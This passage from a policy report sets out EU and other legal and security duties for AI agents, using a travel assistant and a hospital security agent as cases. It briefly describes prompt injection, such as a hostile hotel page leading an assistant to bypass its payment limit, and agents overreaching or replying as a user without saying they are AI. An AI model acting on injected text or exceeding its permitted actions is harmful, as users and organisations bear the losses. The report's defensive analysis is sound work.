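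The SOC agent is a harder case because a hospital is critical infrastructure and its logs are sensitive. The agencies say a person should review or approve certain actions, including system resets and outgoing network connections, and isolating a computer is a similar step. The AI Now Institute would keep agents out of cyber defence altogether.

However, the guidance allows several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions and reserves human approval for high-stakes ones. An isolation that affects one laptop, needs two independent records and expires after 30 minutes could count as moderate-stakes. Waiting for a person also delays the isolation, which the low-risk rule doesn't take into account. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Announcing the CoSAI Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems* warns against constraining agents so much that they become ineffective, though the coalition's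 members include companies that sell agents.

A SOC agent that has read-only tools and sends every verdict to an analyst comes close to meeting the guidance. An agent that isolates laptops on its own does not meet it on a plain reading, even with good limits. The guidance is not binding, so the hospital may still decide that the benefit justifies automatic isolation. It should then record its reasons, the limits and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

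### The French and German principles and the ETSI standard

France and Germany base their approach on zero trust, the rule that being inside an organisation's network is not enough reason to trust a user or program. A booking tool built this way checks a request from the company's own search agent as carefully as one from outside.

The French agency ANSSI and its German counterpart, the BSI, first published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* in August 2025, and ANSSI published a summary under the same title in 2026. The Universidad de los Andes' catalogue of AI policy lists the paper's six principles: authentication and authorisation; restrictions on input and output; sandboxing; monitoring, reporting and control; threat intelligence; and awareness.

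The European standards body ETSI covers AI systems in general in its standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to a UK government code of practice and to guidelines from the US agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

| | French and German principles | EN 304 223 |
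|---|---|---|
| Form | Six principles, no prescribed technology | 13 principles in five phases, from design to disposal, with numbered requirements |
| Permissions | Limit access rights to what is needed | Grant only what the function requires, after a risk assessment |
| Human oversight | People supervise critical decisions | Where oversight is a safeguard, technical measures must support it |
| Legal force | None | None unless a law or contract refers to it |

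The French and German principles fit agents more closely, since sandboxing and output restrictions limit what a deceived model can do. EN 304 223 is easier to audit. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, and ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity. But the standard has no specific rules on tool calls or payments. A company that classed payment as a necessary function could plausibly meet the standard's requirements with an assistant that pays without the user's approval.

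Under its rule on oversight, a company that relies on human oversight must design, verify and maintain the technical measures behind it, so adding an approve button isn't enough. A travel company would need evidence that people using the button refuse bad bookings, because the studies of approval fatigue show that it can't assume they will.

EN 304 223 also requires developers who can't resolve a security threat to tell the organisation running the system, which must then tell its users. Prompt injection is such a threat. The BSI says in a separate guide that no single measure reliably stops hostile instructions hidden in web pages or emails, according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

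### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages.

#### Which agents it covers

Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent depends more on how the company delivers it than on what it does. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July, explains that the Act covers software that users download, install or otherwise run on their side, but usually not software that runs remotely.

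A travel assistant available only through a website would therefore usually fall outside the Act. If the same assistant were a phone app, the Act would cover it, along with any cloud processing that the company designed and the app needs to work. The Act also covers a SOC agent that a hospital installs on its own servers, but usually not one that the hospital uses as a vendor's online service. Both versions of each agent have the same weakness to prompt injection, so whether the Act covers an agent is a poor guide to its risk. Another EU law, the NIS 2 directive, narrows the gap in coverage by setting security duties for many cloud providers, managed security services and hospitals.

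The makers' duties mostly don't apply to open-source agents unless someone charges for them or earns money from them in certain other ways. A company that builds one into a paid product has to examine the agent and meet the makers' duties for the whole product.

The Act also requires stricter assessment for a list of "important" products, which includes browsers and SIEM systems. A product's core function decides whether it belongs on the list, so a browser with a built-in agent probably does, but a travel app that can open web pages probably doesn't.

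#### Reporting, since 11 September 2026

Makers must now report two kinds of event: a vulnerability that an attacker is actively exploiting, and a severe incident affecting the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware.
2. A full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.
3. A final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

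Companies file reports through a single online platform, which was live by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The reporting duty also covers products that were already on sale.

The Act was not written with agents in mind, so applying these definitions requires some interpretation. If a hostile hotel page caused an installed assistant to bypass its payment limit, the company would have strong reasons to treat this as an exploited vulnerability. A booking for the wrong week, made without an attacker, would normally be neither kind of event. Much of the overreach described in this report may therefore never be recorded under the CRA.

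#### Design and support, from 11 December 2027

The main duties are still a year away. Makers will have to assess the product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings, test it regularly and fix vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or less if people will use the product for a shorter time. They will also have to review whether new threats call for new tests.

The risk assessment leaves less room for commercial judgement than ETSI's EN 304 223, which lets operators weigh the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk. Under the Commission's reading, as Orrick describes it, neither sets the threshold. If available measures can't deal adequately with a risk, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Since no filter reliably stops prompt injection, this is a strong legal argument for taking powers away from the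 agent instead of adding another filter.

An update that changes the product's purpose or significantly changes its risks can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment of the affected parts. Letting a search-only assistant make payments would probably qualify.

#### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act adds few requirements for these two agents. Its rules on human oversight and cybersecurity apply to high-risk systems, and booking travel isn't on the high-risk list. Safety components of critical infrastructure are on the list, but the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. A SOC agent that also controlled a hospital's ventilation would need a new legal assessment.

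One duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A travel assistant that writes to hotel staff should therefore identify itself as AI. Meta's Muse, which replied to a buyer from Matt Robb's own account, shows what can go wrong when an assistant doesn't do this, although that sale took place in Canada.

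The Commission has left the overlap between the AI Act and the CRA to possible later guidance.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

The best-known case involves a chatbot that could only answer questions, not take actions. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could apply for the discount after travelling, but this contradicted the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

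The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but later law is consistent with it. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that they weren't at fault.

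The company that supplied the software can also be held responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California decided in July 2024 that a job applicant could proceed with a claim against the maker of a screening tool as the employers' agent, but it did not decide whether the company was liable.

None of these settles what happens when a travel assistant books the wrong room. Three relationships matter:

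- **The traveller and the hotel.** The booking may well bind the traveller. In almost every American state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.
- **The traveller and the travel company.** EU package-travel rules make a trader liable for technical defects in its booking system and, if it agreed to arrange a package, for errors made during booking. A flight and hotel that the traveller approves on one screen could count as a package. Whether a model's misreading is such an error is untested.
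- **The travel company and its suppliers.** Their contracts decide whether the company can recover its loss from the model's provider, so it should settle this before launch.

The EU's Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data without proving that the maker was negligent. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help a traveller who paid for the wrong hotel. It could help a patient injured because a defective SOC agent took a hospital system offline. Whether the hospital could recover its own losses would depend mostly on its contract with the vendor.

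Payment records and logs can show what happened, but they don't determine who pays for a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability in their policies in advance. A travel company could go further and promise to refund any booking outside the limits a user approved, which would put the cost on the party best able to prevent the mistake.

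### Checklist for a company selling an agent in the EU

These are the main legal duties discussed here, as of December 2026. Each depends on the product falling within the law's scope.

| Legal duty | Source | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, starting within 24 hours | Cyber Resilience Act | Now |
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with AI | AI Act | Now |
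| Report a personal-data breach within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | General Data Protection Regulation | Now |
| Answer for errors in booking a package | Package Travel Directive | Now |
| Compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost personal data caused by a defective product | Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
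| Assess risks, set secure defaults, test regularly and provide security support | Cyber Resilience Act | From 11 December 2027 |

The following is advice, although ignoring it may make a legal duty harder to meet:

- Keep the agent to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and record the reasons for any exception.
- Let the designer or operator decide which actions need approval.
- Give the agent only the permissions its function requires.
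- Treat requests from the company's own agents as untrusted until ordinary code has checked them.
- Hire independent testers, and test again after a major update.
- Tell users which threats remain unsolved.
- Name the person who answers for the agent's mistakes.
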